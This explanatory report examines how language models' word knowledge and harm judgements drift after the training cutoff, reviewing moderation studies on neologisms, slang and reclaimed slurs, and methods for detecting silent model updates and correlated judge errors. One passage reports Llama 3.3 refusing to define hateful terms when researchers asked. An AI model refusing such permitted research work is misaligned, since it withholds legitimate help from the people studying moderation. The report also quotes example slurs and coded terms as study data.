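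The larger problem with an update is its effect on the rest of the model. *EvoEdit* (2025) found that established editing methods, including AlphaEdit, deteriorate markedly when a developer makes edits one after another. Later training also erodes earlier edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), measures of editing success fell by an average of 38 per cent after full fine-tuning and 29 per cent after LoRA. A developer who adds new words and then fine-tunes the model to change its style may have to add some of the words again.

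Training on new material can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on outdated names for birds made a model behave as though it were in the nineteenth century, even on topics other than birds. The paper's own experiments show that training on documents can link two behaviours without visible effect until a developer later fine-tunes one of them, so a test run straight after the update could miss the link.

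Each update therefore needs a new round of testing, and businesses that built products on the old version have to check those products too. Monthly updates would require this twelve times a year, while a new model needs it only once, and its newer training text adds thousands of words along with examples of how people use them.

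## Do judgements about harm change when vocabulary changes?

A released model keeps the same weights until its developer replaces it, so its training fixes both its vocabulary and the standard it applies when judging harm. People continue to coin words, turn ordinary ones into insults and stop being offended by others. Companies use language models to screen posts and to decide which requests to refuse. As language changes, these decisions can shift or become less accurate, even with the same model.

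### Three kinds of drift

A language model can miss an old harm when a new name for it came into use after the training cutoff. Suppose a model gives good warnings about investment fraud, but its training text ends before English speakers began using "pig butchering" for one form of it. A user who asks whether his mother has fallen for pig butchering may get an answer about livestock instead of a warning about fraud.

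A model can also flag harmless slang. If its training data used "slay" only to mean killing, it may treat "you slayed at the wedding" as a reference to violence when the writer meant it as praise.

A model can judge how offensive a word is by an outdated norm. A neutral word may have become an insult since the model's training, or the people targeted by an insult may have reclaimed it. For example, "queer" was long a term of abuse, but many people now use it to describe themselves. A model trained on both uses can still treat the word as more or less offensive than current speakers do.

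These errors can come from misunderstanding a word or from applying the wrong standard to it, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. Suppose a website bans insults, and someone posts "The gammon by the window is complaining again", using "gammon" as an insult.

| How the model reads "gammon" | Verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ham | Allowed | It misunderstood the word |
| An insult | Allowed | It understood the word but did not apply the rule |
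| Ham | Removed | It reached the right verdict for another reason, such as the irritable tone |
| An insult | Removed | It understood the word and applied the rule |

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask the model for the word's meaning as well as a judgement about harm, or supply the meaning and see whether the judgement changes. Many moderation studies record only the judgement.

### Replacing one word with a newer one

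Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested whether a new word changes how a model classifies a sentence when the meaning stays the same. They used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. One sentence in each pair contains a neologism, and the other has an ordinary word in its place. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not, and the team then told 20 models to classify each sentence as "respectful" or "toxic".

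A label flip occurs when a model gives the two sentences in a pair different verdicts. For example, it might call "My brother was doomscrolling all through dinner" toxic but "My brother was reading bad news all through dinner" respectful. The label flip rate is

(1/*N*) × Σ **1**[*ŷ*(*s*₁) ≠ *ŷ*(*s*₂)],

where *N* is the number of pairs, *s*₁ is the sentence with the ordinary word, *s*₂ is the one with the neologism, and *ŷ* is the model's verdict. The bracket counts as 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match, so a model that changes its verdict on one pair in four has a rate of 25 per cent.

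The table shows six of the models. The F1 score for a label combines the share of sentences belonging to that label that the model finds and the share of its uses of the label that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Label flip rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large (Google, open) | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | 0.49 |
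| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r1 (a small hate speech classifier) | 3.5% | 0.65 |
| Perspective API (Google's toxicity scorer) | 2.9% | 0.71 |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.48 |

Six of the 20 models flipped more than 10 per cent of their verdicts. GPT-4o's rate was 9.44 per cent, or about 32 pairs.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model understood the new words. The Moderation API never flipped because it gave every sentence the same label. A system could also keep its labels stable by ignoring any word it doesn't recognise, but it would then miss any insult that depends on that word.

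The flips also come more from false alarms than from missed hate. Judging by the scores of models that called everything respectful, only about 6 per cent of the sentences, or roughly 21 pairs, were hateful. GPT-4o flipped about 32 pairs, so at least a third of its flips must have involved harmless sentences, and the true share is probably much higher. In each harmless pair it flipped, it wrongly called one version toxic.

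It's less clear that the words' newness caused the flips. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training cutoff was September 2021, so it should have flipped more often on later words if unfamiliarity were the main reason. But its rate was 12.4 per cent for words from 2020 and the same for words from 2022, with a peak of 21.8 per cent in between. Flips were also slightly less common on average for semantic neologisms than for other types.

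Di Bonaventura and colleagues also report no control that replaced the ordinary word with another ordinary word. Some models change their answers after any small rewording, and a neologism can be cruder or more casual than the word it replaces. If swapping "reading bad news" for "looking at grim headlines" also flipped 9 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts, the new words would have had no special effect. Such a control would make the test much more informative, especially for a developer who wanted to repeat it as new words appear.

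### Judging newer posts

In their other experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues gave the same models 3,000 posts that people wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2022. Most models were worse at identifying hateful posts from later years, but better at identifying harmless ones. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell with each year of posts, from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022.

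The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones. But the share of hateful posts also fell, from about half in 2017 to about 29 per cent in 2022. These estimates are inferred from the scores for harmless posts of FLAN-T5-small, a small model that never correctly identified a hateful post. When hateful posts become rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags are false alarms, which lowers its F1 score.

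Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless ones, however many of the posts are hateful. Its F1 score for hateful posts is 0.76 when half the posts are hateful and 0.63 when 29 per cent are. GPT-4o's results are close to these figures, so the smaller share of hateful posts could explain most of its decline. New vocabulary, new topics or changing views of what is offensive might explain the rest, but the researchers did not try to separate their effects.

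Earlier systems seem to have had a larger problem. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) reports that the accuracy of an older set of hate speech classifiers fell from 90 to 76 per cent on a newer collection of posts. Part of that drop may come from differences in how the two collections were labelled, since people often disagree about what counts as hate speech. Ali and colleagues blame outdated word lists, which miss new slurs and flag words that people now use innocently. They searched for new slurs automatically by finding words that appear in similar contexts to known ones. Human reviewers rejected 36 per cent of the candidates as harmless or irrelevant, so updating a word list without human review could create new false alarms.

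### Do ordinary benchmarks predict these results?

Developers often use fixed hate speech benchmarks to show that a model is safe. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their 20 models on four of these benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from their two experiments. They report rank correlations between −0.31 and 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relationship and −1 a reversed ranking. They conclude that a high score on a fixed benchmark does not predict good performance as language changes.

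These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 20 models. The 90 per cent confidence intervals all include zero, and the one for the HateCheck benchmark and the Reddit posts runs from −0.59 to 0.13. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship or a weak one in either direction.

A more serious problem is that the published correlations don't match the published scores. Calculated from those scores, the rank correlations between the models' average scores on the Reddit posts and their scores on each fixed benchmark are 0.66 to 0.75. The correlation between two of the fixed benchmarks, HateCheck and Dynabench, is 0.93, but the paper reports 0.39. The reported figures therefore look like a calculation error, and the fixed benchmarks seem to have predicted performance on the Reddit posts fairly well.

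Part of this agreement comes from a few models that did badly on everything, and the order among the better models changed. RoBERTa-dyna-r4, a classifier trained on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions of it, came first on HateCheck but ninth on the Reddit posts. GPT-4o came fifth on HateCheck and first on the Reddit posts. So a fixed benchmark can identify a weak model but may not show which of two good models will perform better on newer posts.

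GPT-4o, the newest of these systems, is now several generations old, and many of the others are small models from 2022 or 2023. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would reverse its judgement.

### Harmful Chinese words that look harmless

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University tested more recent models on words that are the only harmful part of a sentence. *New Terms, New Toxicity* lists 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have gained a harmful use. One is "Android", which some people use for someone they consider poor or tasteless, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. The list covers insults, politically sensitive topics, immoral behaviour, adult content and illegal activities.

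The researchers collected candidates from slang websites, earlier datasets and comments on the social platform Weibo. For each one, they gave the top nine Google results to the language model Qwen3-Max, which decided whether the term had an established harmful use. They also had the model write an example sentence for each term, with instructions to express the harm only through that term. Four people then checked the entries in two rounds.

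The main test had 490 harmful sentences and 134 harmless ones, all containing neologisms. A second test used 368 sentences in which any abuse was of the ordinary kind. The table gives percentages.

| System | Harmful neologism sentences detected | Accuracy on all neologism sentences | Accuracy on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9 | 25.8 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 65.3 | 93.2 |
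| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 | 70.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.5 | 81.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8 | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| SeTox (Qwen2.5 7B trained to search) | 92.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |

The language models in the table did almost equally well on ordinary sentences, so they seem to have had similar standards for what counts as harmful. Their results on neologisms differed widely, which suggests that the weaker models usually failed to understand the words. GPT-4o missed 44 per cent of the harmful neologism sentences, while Gemini 3 Flash, released about a year and a half later, missed 8 per cent. Newer models generally did better, but they were often also more capable or had more Chinese text in their training data.

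Specialised moderation systems performed worst. Baidu's moderation service detected none of the harmful neologism sentences. Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety-screening model, classified 25.0 per cent of the neologism sentences correctly, but a system that labelled every sentence safe would have scored 21.5 per cent.

The language models rarely made the opposite mistake of flagging harmless sentences. Judging from the published scores, GPT-4o flagged almost none of the 134 harmless sentences, and Gemini 3 Flash flagged about four. This is encouraging, but the researchers generated these sentences to be clearly safe, and real slang is often more ambiguous.

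### What searching added

Cui and colleagues built SeTox by training the small model Qwen2.5 7B to search for unfamiliar terms and use the results to judge whether a sentence is harmful. It detected 92.9 per cent of the harmful sentences, only about five sentences more than Gemini 3 Flash. The other models in the comparison could not search.

Most of the improvement came from the training. When the researchers trained the same model without a search tool, its detection rate rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent, and search added only 5 more points. They trained it on about half of the terms and tested it on the rest, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. It seems to have learned to treat an odd phrase in a negative sentence as a likely insult.

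That suspicion could produce the right verdict without any understanding of the word. One insult is written with characters that mean "ice deep underground" but sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill". The version without search correctly flagged a sentence containing it, but wrongly explained that it mocked someone for being emotionally cold. That explanation would mislead a moderator about what the writer had said.

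The advantage of search may also be smaller in practice, because SeTox looked terms up on Google, and the researchers had accepted a term only if Google's first page of results showed its harmful use. The test therefore excluded insults that nobody had yet explained online.

The results also don't show how detection changes at a training cutoff. The researchers label terms "known" or "unknown" according to whether Qwen2.5 7B could explain them, so an "unknown" term might be years old. Other Qwen models also did worse on the unknown terms. Qwen3-Max, for example, detected 90.2 per cent of the sentences with known terms and 81.3 per cent of those with unknown ones. But language models from other developers did about equally well on both groups. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, detected 92.1 and 91.5 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B detected 52.4 per cent of the sentences whose terms it couldn't explain, which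 again shows that a model can reach the right verdict without knowing what a term means.

Cui and colleagues describe one case with a clear date. The term "spring mountain philosophy", which mocks people who scheme against the common interest, dates from a Chinese television gala in February 2024. Qwen2.5 7B, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, made up a different meaning for the term and judged a sentence containing it safe. SeTox looked the term up and flagged the sentence.

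Some of SeTox's remaining errors were unrelated to vocabulary. In one case, it correctly identified a coded term for gay films but classified the sentence as safe. The researchers marked this as wrong because distributing such films is illegal in China, so the disagreement was about which rule to apply.

### Youth slang

A familiar phrase can be friendly or cruel depending on who says it to whom. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, studied this in the language of children born since 2010. They collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, and tested how well 18 parents, 12 professional moderators, 24 children aged 11 to 14 and four AI models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) understood them. Each group had to explain an expression's basic meaning, recognise how context changed that meaning, and notice when the expression could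 be harmful.

One of the expressions is "let him cook", which means roughly "let him get on with it". Players say it admiringly when someone is building something impressive in a game. They also say it when a weak player boasts that he can beat them, meaning that they expect him to embarrass himself. "You ate that up" is usually praise for doing something well, but a lukewarm version under a classmate's selfie can mock her.

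Mehta and Giunchiglia found significant gaps in the models' understanding of such language. Learning more definitions would close only some of them. "Let him cook" can be encouraging or mocking, so a model that learns one fixed meaning will either miss the mockery or flag friendly messages. The model needs the surrounding conversation to judge the phrase, but moderation systems often receive one message at a time. The study's participant groups were small and the models are now old, but children's slang would probably still be a demanding test because its users change it quickly and adults write little about it.

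### The language of extremist groups

Some groups develop vocabularies that outsiders can barely follow. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Experts on these groups marked which of 3,050 candidate words from each forum would suggest that a person belonged to the group. The researchers then gave seven open models the same task. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 score of 80.0 per cent for Incels and 64.4 per cent for Stormfront.

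Llama 3.3 defined the words much more accurately when it had more context. It correctly defined 44.7 per cent of the Incels terms when given only the word and a general description of in-group language, and 90.3 per cent when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word. Ten posts raised its score on the Stormfront terms to 73.5 per cent. Incels users often build words from the same few parts, while Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from a sentence.

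When the models had to decide whether a word belonged to a group's vocabulary, the same example posts led them to accept more of the real in-group words but also more ordinary ones, perhaps because the prompt mentioned where the posts came from. A moderation system could make the same mistake by treating everything from a suspicious forum as coded. De Kock and colleagues point out that in-group language is not necessarily hateful, since people in these groups also use it to talk about harmless subjects.

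Safety training can also keep a model from interpreting hateful terms. In a few cases, Llama 3.3 declined to define a term because it contained hate speech, mostly when the prompt didn't explain that the question was for research. Developers also commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models won't imitate it, which may leave them less able to recognise it. In a separate experiment, further training a small classifier on the forum posts improved its ratings of how radical other texts were by up to about 5 points, even though many of those texts came from different movements.

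Some coded words are easier to understand than others. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 could understand distorted anti-Muslim slurs from extremist platforms. Most of these slurs keep part of a recognisable word and add something unpleasant, so their spelling reveals the target and the hostility. The model had more trouble identifying the stereotypes behind the posts.

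### When a word's standing changes

A model has to distinguish two senses of a word such as "snowflake", which still means an ice crystal but is also an insult for someone who takes offence easily. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, searched for English words that gained a derogatory sense and kept a harmless one. They started with more than 20,000 entries from existing lists of offensive words, checked them against newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024, and ended with 19. Moderators could use the list to check whether a system flags harmless uses of these words as well as insults.

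The way the researchers built the list gives some evidence about models' sense of changing norms. They worried that models treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive, so in an early step they hid the word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions. Later, they asked two Gemini 3 models to judge 522 words twice, once as a linguist from the early twentieth century and once as a modern one. They counted a word as having changed if the two verdicts differed.

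Repeated runs of the same model produced lists of changed words that overlapped by only about 20 per cent, and lists from the two models overlapped by about 5 per cent. Franzese and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times and kept the 23 words that appeared at least once in both models' lists. They then removed four by hand.

These figures overstate how erratically the models would judge a single post. A word appears on a list only if the model gives it different verdicts in the two roles, so one changed answer can add or remove it. Even so, a moderator probably can't correct an outdated norm just by telling a model to apply the standards of a certain year. Old books and newspapers document the early twentieth century well, but a model has read nothing about how people will regard a word after its cutoff.

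The 19-word list includes only words that changed from neutral to derogatory, partly because the old newspapers rarely printed slurs. It therefore can't show how models handle insults that their targets have reclaimed.

### Reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective API would classify slurs in social media posts as reclaimed or derogatory. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

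No system reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general models. Such mistakes can silence the people that rules against slurs are meant to protect.

The researchers also gave the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main problem. This approach only worked with systems that take their policy from the prompt, since a company can't change the standard other systems apply by rewriting the instructions.

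This is the clearest evidence here that a model can learn a word's meaning and still fail to apply the right norm. But the task is hard for anyone who sees only the post. When judging each post, the community members assumed its author belonged to their group, and a real moderation system usually lacks that information. The models were also fairly old and mostly small, with GPT-4o the strongest. Some of the moderation systems only label text as safe or unsafe, so the researchers had to count "unsafe" as "derogatory", although a system might flag a reclaimed slur for a different reason.

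### Beyond hate speech

The same failures can affect judgements about other kinds of harm. The Chinese terms collected by Cui and colleagues include references to crime and sexual content. Insults were the hardest category for both SeTox and its base model to detect, which the researchers attribute to how quickly insults change. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined video feeds for teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, and found coded terms in at least 11 per cent of 1,755 potentially harmful videos. This figure measures how often people use such terms, not how often a model misses them.

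In one example, de Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to translate a forum post about a film's plot into plain English, and it translated the forum's word for suicide as "forming romantic relationships". The same error in a message about the writer's own suicide plans could hide a call for help.

Misunderstanding a new word can do more damage than a wrong moderation verdict. In an invented example, teenagers start calling a strong sedative "duskmilk", and one of them asks a chatbot whether it's all right to have a beer with it. The model may have learned to warn people about mixing alcohol and sedatives, but it won't apply that rule if it mistakes duskmilk for a bedtime drink, and a friendly answer could put the user in danger. A model that notices the unfamiliar word can search for it or ask what it is before answering.

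## How can a deployed model be monitored as language changes?

Suppose a company uses a language model to remove insults from a website, and by the company's count the model catches fewer in March than in September. The developer may have changed the model. Users may have switched to insults the model doesn't recognise. Or the people who grade a sample of its decisions may now object to words they accepted six months earlier. Each cause needs a different fix, so the company first has to find out which one applies.

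### Three things that can change

To isolate one cause, the company has to hold the other two still.

| Possible cause | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The posts and the correct verdicts | The date on which the model judges the posts |
| The inputs | The model version and the rule it applies | The wording, with a new word in one post and an older equivalent in the other |
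| The correct answer | The posts | The date on which people label them |

For the last comparison, people relabel a set of old posts without seeing the earlier labels. Reviewers always disagree to some extent, so the company also has to measure how often two groups differ when they label the same posts in the same week. Only disagreement beyond that level suggests that norms have changed.

Correct answers can also change suddenly when a legislature amends a law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on legal questions whose answers depended on amendments made after their training cutoffs. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40 per cent of the time, but its legal reasoning was never right. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so random guessing would get about half of those right. A company that recorded only the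 outcomes would therefore have overestimated the model's knowledge of the amended laws.

### When the model changes

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The March version of GPT-4 directly answered 21 per cent of 100 sensitive questions, and the June version 5 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the share rose from 2 to 8 per cent. On 1,506 opinion survey questions, the share GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent.

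The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered nearly all the survey questions, but 27 per cent of the answers changed between them. The researchers ran each version twice to measure how much the answers varied by chance. Answers differed between runs on 2.8 per cent of the questions for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, so most of the change came from the update. Any later test of this kind also needs repeat runs of each version as a baseline.

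In the study's best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, so the drop doesn't show that its mathematical ability collapsed. The same version would have scored close to 100 per cent on a test made up only of composite numbers. A moderation model that starts flagging more posts could likewise look better or worse depending on how many of the test posts are harmful.

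Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled, but providers also change models without announcing it. Besides training a model further, a provider can compress its weights or edit its system prompt, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to keep using a fixed one. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

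None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. None tied its content policy to a particular model version either, so an outsider can't always tell whether a verdict changed because of the model or the policy. The same post can also get different results from the same GPT-5 model depending on the hosting service, because Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

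*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test for unannounced changes to a model. The test sends the model the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares the averages of two batches. It then reshuffles the results between the batches many times and counts how often a random split produces a larger difference than the real one. If that rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

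This test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the providers. But only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through one large gateway return the probabilities the test needs. The test also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or show which behaviour changed, so a company that gets an alarm still has to rerun its own fixed set of posts.

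### Finding out what a model knows

Once a company knows that its model is stable, it can estimate when the model's knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to do this. They sampled about 80,000 news stories from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 (about seven for each week of news) whose answers were hard to predict before the news broke. The model under test answers each question or writes that it doesn't know. Another model scores the answer from 0 to 2 by how closely it matches a reference answer, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average score drops abruptly.

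| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates of abrupt drops | Declined to answer after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2023 | 32% |

The final drop usually came close to the stated cutoff, but for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, it came ten months earlier. That model also still attempted about two-thirds of the later questions, which makes it a greater risk than a model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

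The drops in February 2023 are harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was trained in separate stages, with thinner coverage of later events. But 12 of their 35 models, from nine developers, have their first drop within the same two weeks that month, and nine developers are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training at the same time. The questions may get harder then, or the web text that all these developers use may get thinner. Grok 4 shows no such drop, so the cause doesn't affect every model.

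LLMLagBench measures knowledge of events. A big news story reaches thousands of pages within a day, while slang spreads slowly, so a model may answer questions about a month's news correctly but fail to define that month's new words. A company could better find the effective cutoff for vocabulary by asking the model to define words whose dates of appearance are known, as Kim and colleagues did in Korean.

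Cheng and colleagues used a method that requires no questions. It relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Cheng and colleagues saved a version of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month with the lowest average perplexity. For Pythia, an open model trained on a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, it was March 2020. For RedPajama it was in mid-2019, although the training data included a copy from 2023.

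A company could do something similar with posts from a forum whose slang it cares about. For Wikipedia, about 100 articles were enough for a stable result, while 50 gave a noisier one. But a forum's topics change from month to month along with its words, which could make the result less clear. The method also requires the probability of every token in a supplied text, which is easy to get from an open-weight model but not from most commercial services. The year implied by a base model's verb tenses is quicker to find, but it gives one date for all subjects.

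### A check to repeat every few months

An effective cutoff doesn't show which new words alter a model's judgements. A company can find those words by repeating the paired-sentence test that Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran on hate speech, using new words each time. "Duskmilk", the invented teenage name for a strong sedative, can serve as an example.

1. Collect new words from the places where the model's users write.
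2. Date each word by its earliest use in the relevant sense, and keep those that are later than the model's effective cutoff.
3. Write a pair of messages for each word, such as "Can I have a beer with duskmilk?" and "Can I have a beer with a sleeping pill?" Add a control that swaps one ordinary term for another, such as "sedative" for "sleeping pill".
4. Give all the messages to the same model version with the same instructions, several times each.
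5. Count how often the verdict changes for the new words and for the controls. For a chatbot, the verdict could be whether the answer includes a warning.
6. Ask people who use the words to review every flip and a random sample of the pairs that didn't flip.

Without the controls, the company would blame new vocabulary for changes that any rewording could cause. Reviewers also have to check that the two messages mean the same thing. "Gammon" is more contemptuous than "older man with conservative opinions", so a model that flags only the first may be right. Pairs that get the same verdict matter too, because the model can be wrong both times, for example by approving a beer with a sedative whichever way the message refers to the sedative.

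Software can do much of the first two steps, as Kim and colleagues' pipeline for Korean shows. Only 19 per cent of the 2,000 candidates it ranked highest were real neologisms, but a human annotator accepted 95.5 per cent of a sample of 200 words that had passed its later checks. Given the sample size, the true figure is probably between 92 and 98 per cent.

When Kim and colleagues adapted the pipeline to English by replacing three language-specific components, a web check found that 87 per cent of the accepted words had emerged after 2015. A moderator needs words from the past few months, so the dating step would have to discard many of these. The percentage also covers only accepted words, so it doesn't measure how many the pipeline missed. The ranking favours candidates that resemble earlier coinages, and the pipeline leaves out new senses of old words, so it would be more likely to find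 "lensfish" than "gammon".

### How many pairs are enough?

In the test by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, GPT-4o's verdict flipped on about 9.4 per cent of 341 pairs. The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.094 × 0.906/341), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so the true rate for pairs like these is probably between 6 and 13 per cent.

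Detecting a change takes more pairs because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose a company wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

pairs in each period. For a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, that is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 430 pairs. With only 100 pairs in each period, the company would miss a doubling of the rate nearly three times out of four.

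Finding 430 new words every few months would be hard. Kim and colleagues had only 82 Korean words from after GPT-5.6 sol's cutoff in February 2026. A company can write several pairs for each word, but a model that misreads a word once will probably misread it again. With *m* pairs per word and a correlation of *r* between results for the same word, *N* pairs carry about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, if a company writes five pairs for each of 100 words and the correlation is 0.5, the 500 pairs carry about as much information as 167 independent ones.

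Missed abuse is even harder to measure because only about 21 of the 341 pairs were hateful. If a model flipped two of those 21, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its flip rate would run from about 3 to 29 per cent. A company that mainly worries about missed abuse therefore has to collect harmful examples deliberately. Comparing two versions of a model usually takes fewer pairs, since both can judge the same sentences.

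### Checkers with the same blind spot

Reviewing hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so companies often use a second language model as a judge. Suppose a chatbot says that a beer with duskmilk is fine because duskmilk is a warm bedtime drink. A judge with the same training cutoff has no better information about the word, so it may well approve the answer. A separate classifier that screens the chatbot's output can miss the error for the same reason.

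Using a language model to write the tests creates a less obvious problem. A model asked for recent slang will mostly supply words from its own training data, which the model being tested may also have learned. The tested model could then get a perfect score on a test that contains no new words.

Language models share errors even on ordinary material. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges tend to accept a wrong answer if they would have given the same one. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer.

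Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The formula for several pairs per word also applies here. It gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, so the ten judges provide roughly as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. Using a different kind of judge does not necessarily help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for such decisions.

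These studies did not focus on new vocabulary. The correlation could be higher there, because a word coined after every judge's cutoff is missing from all their training data. Even a reference answer may not be enough to correct a judge. The model that scores answers in LLMLagBench has knowledge up to around July 2024, by the benchmark's own measure. It agreed well with two human annotators on 500 questions, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that it can reward plausible errors. In their example, it could give a high score to "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" as an answer to a question about the date of his death, March 21, 2025.

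### Giving the checker better information

A judge with a search tool can look up "duskmilk" if someone has already explained the word online. A company could also give the judge its own glossary of new terms, but any glossary will be incomplete, which can make it worse than having none.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found this problem with technical standards for the internet. They asked four models to spot answers that cited a standard after a newer one had replaced it. The models received short descriptions of both standards and, in some runs, a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries from the record, so it wrongly listed some replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught.

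| Judge | With the descriptions only | With the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every model except Gemma, but false alarms also returned. A slang glossary could cause similar missed detections if a judge treats a word's absence from the list as a sign that the word is harmless.

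A newer judge should know more of the words, but it will also tend to know fewer of those coined shortly before its own cutoff. The five models that Kim and colleagues tracked year by year could define only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from their cutoff years. To cover the slang of a deployed model's first year, a judge would need a cutoff well after that year ended, and by then the company may have replaced the deployed model.

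The remaining option is human labelers, who must use the words themselves. A moderator in her forties may know no more about the slang of 13-year-olds than the model does. Labelers cost more than software and often disagree, but a company can limit the expense by using their labels to check the judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for measuring how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. To test judges on new language, the set has to contain recent words, and the company has to replace the examples regularly.

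### What developers and official bodies do after release

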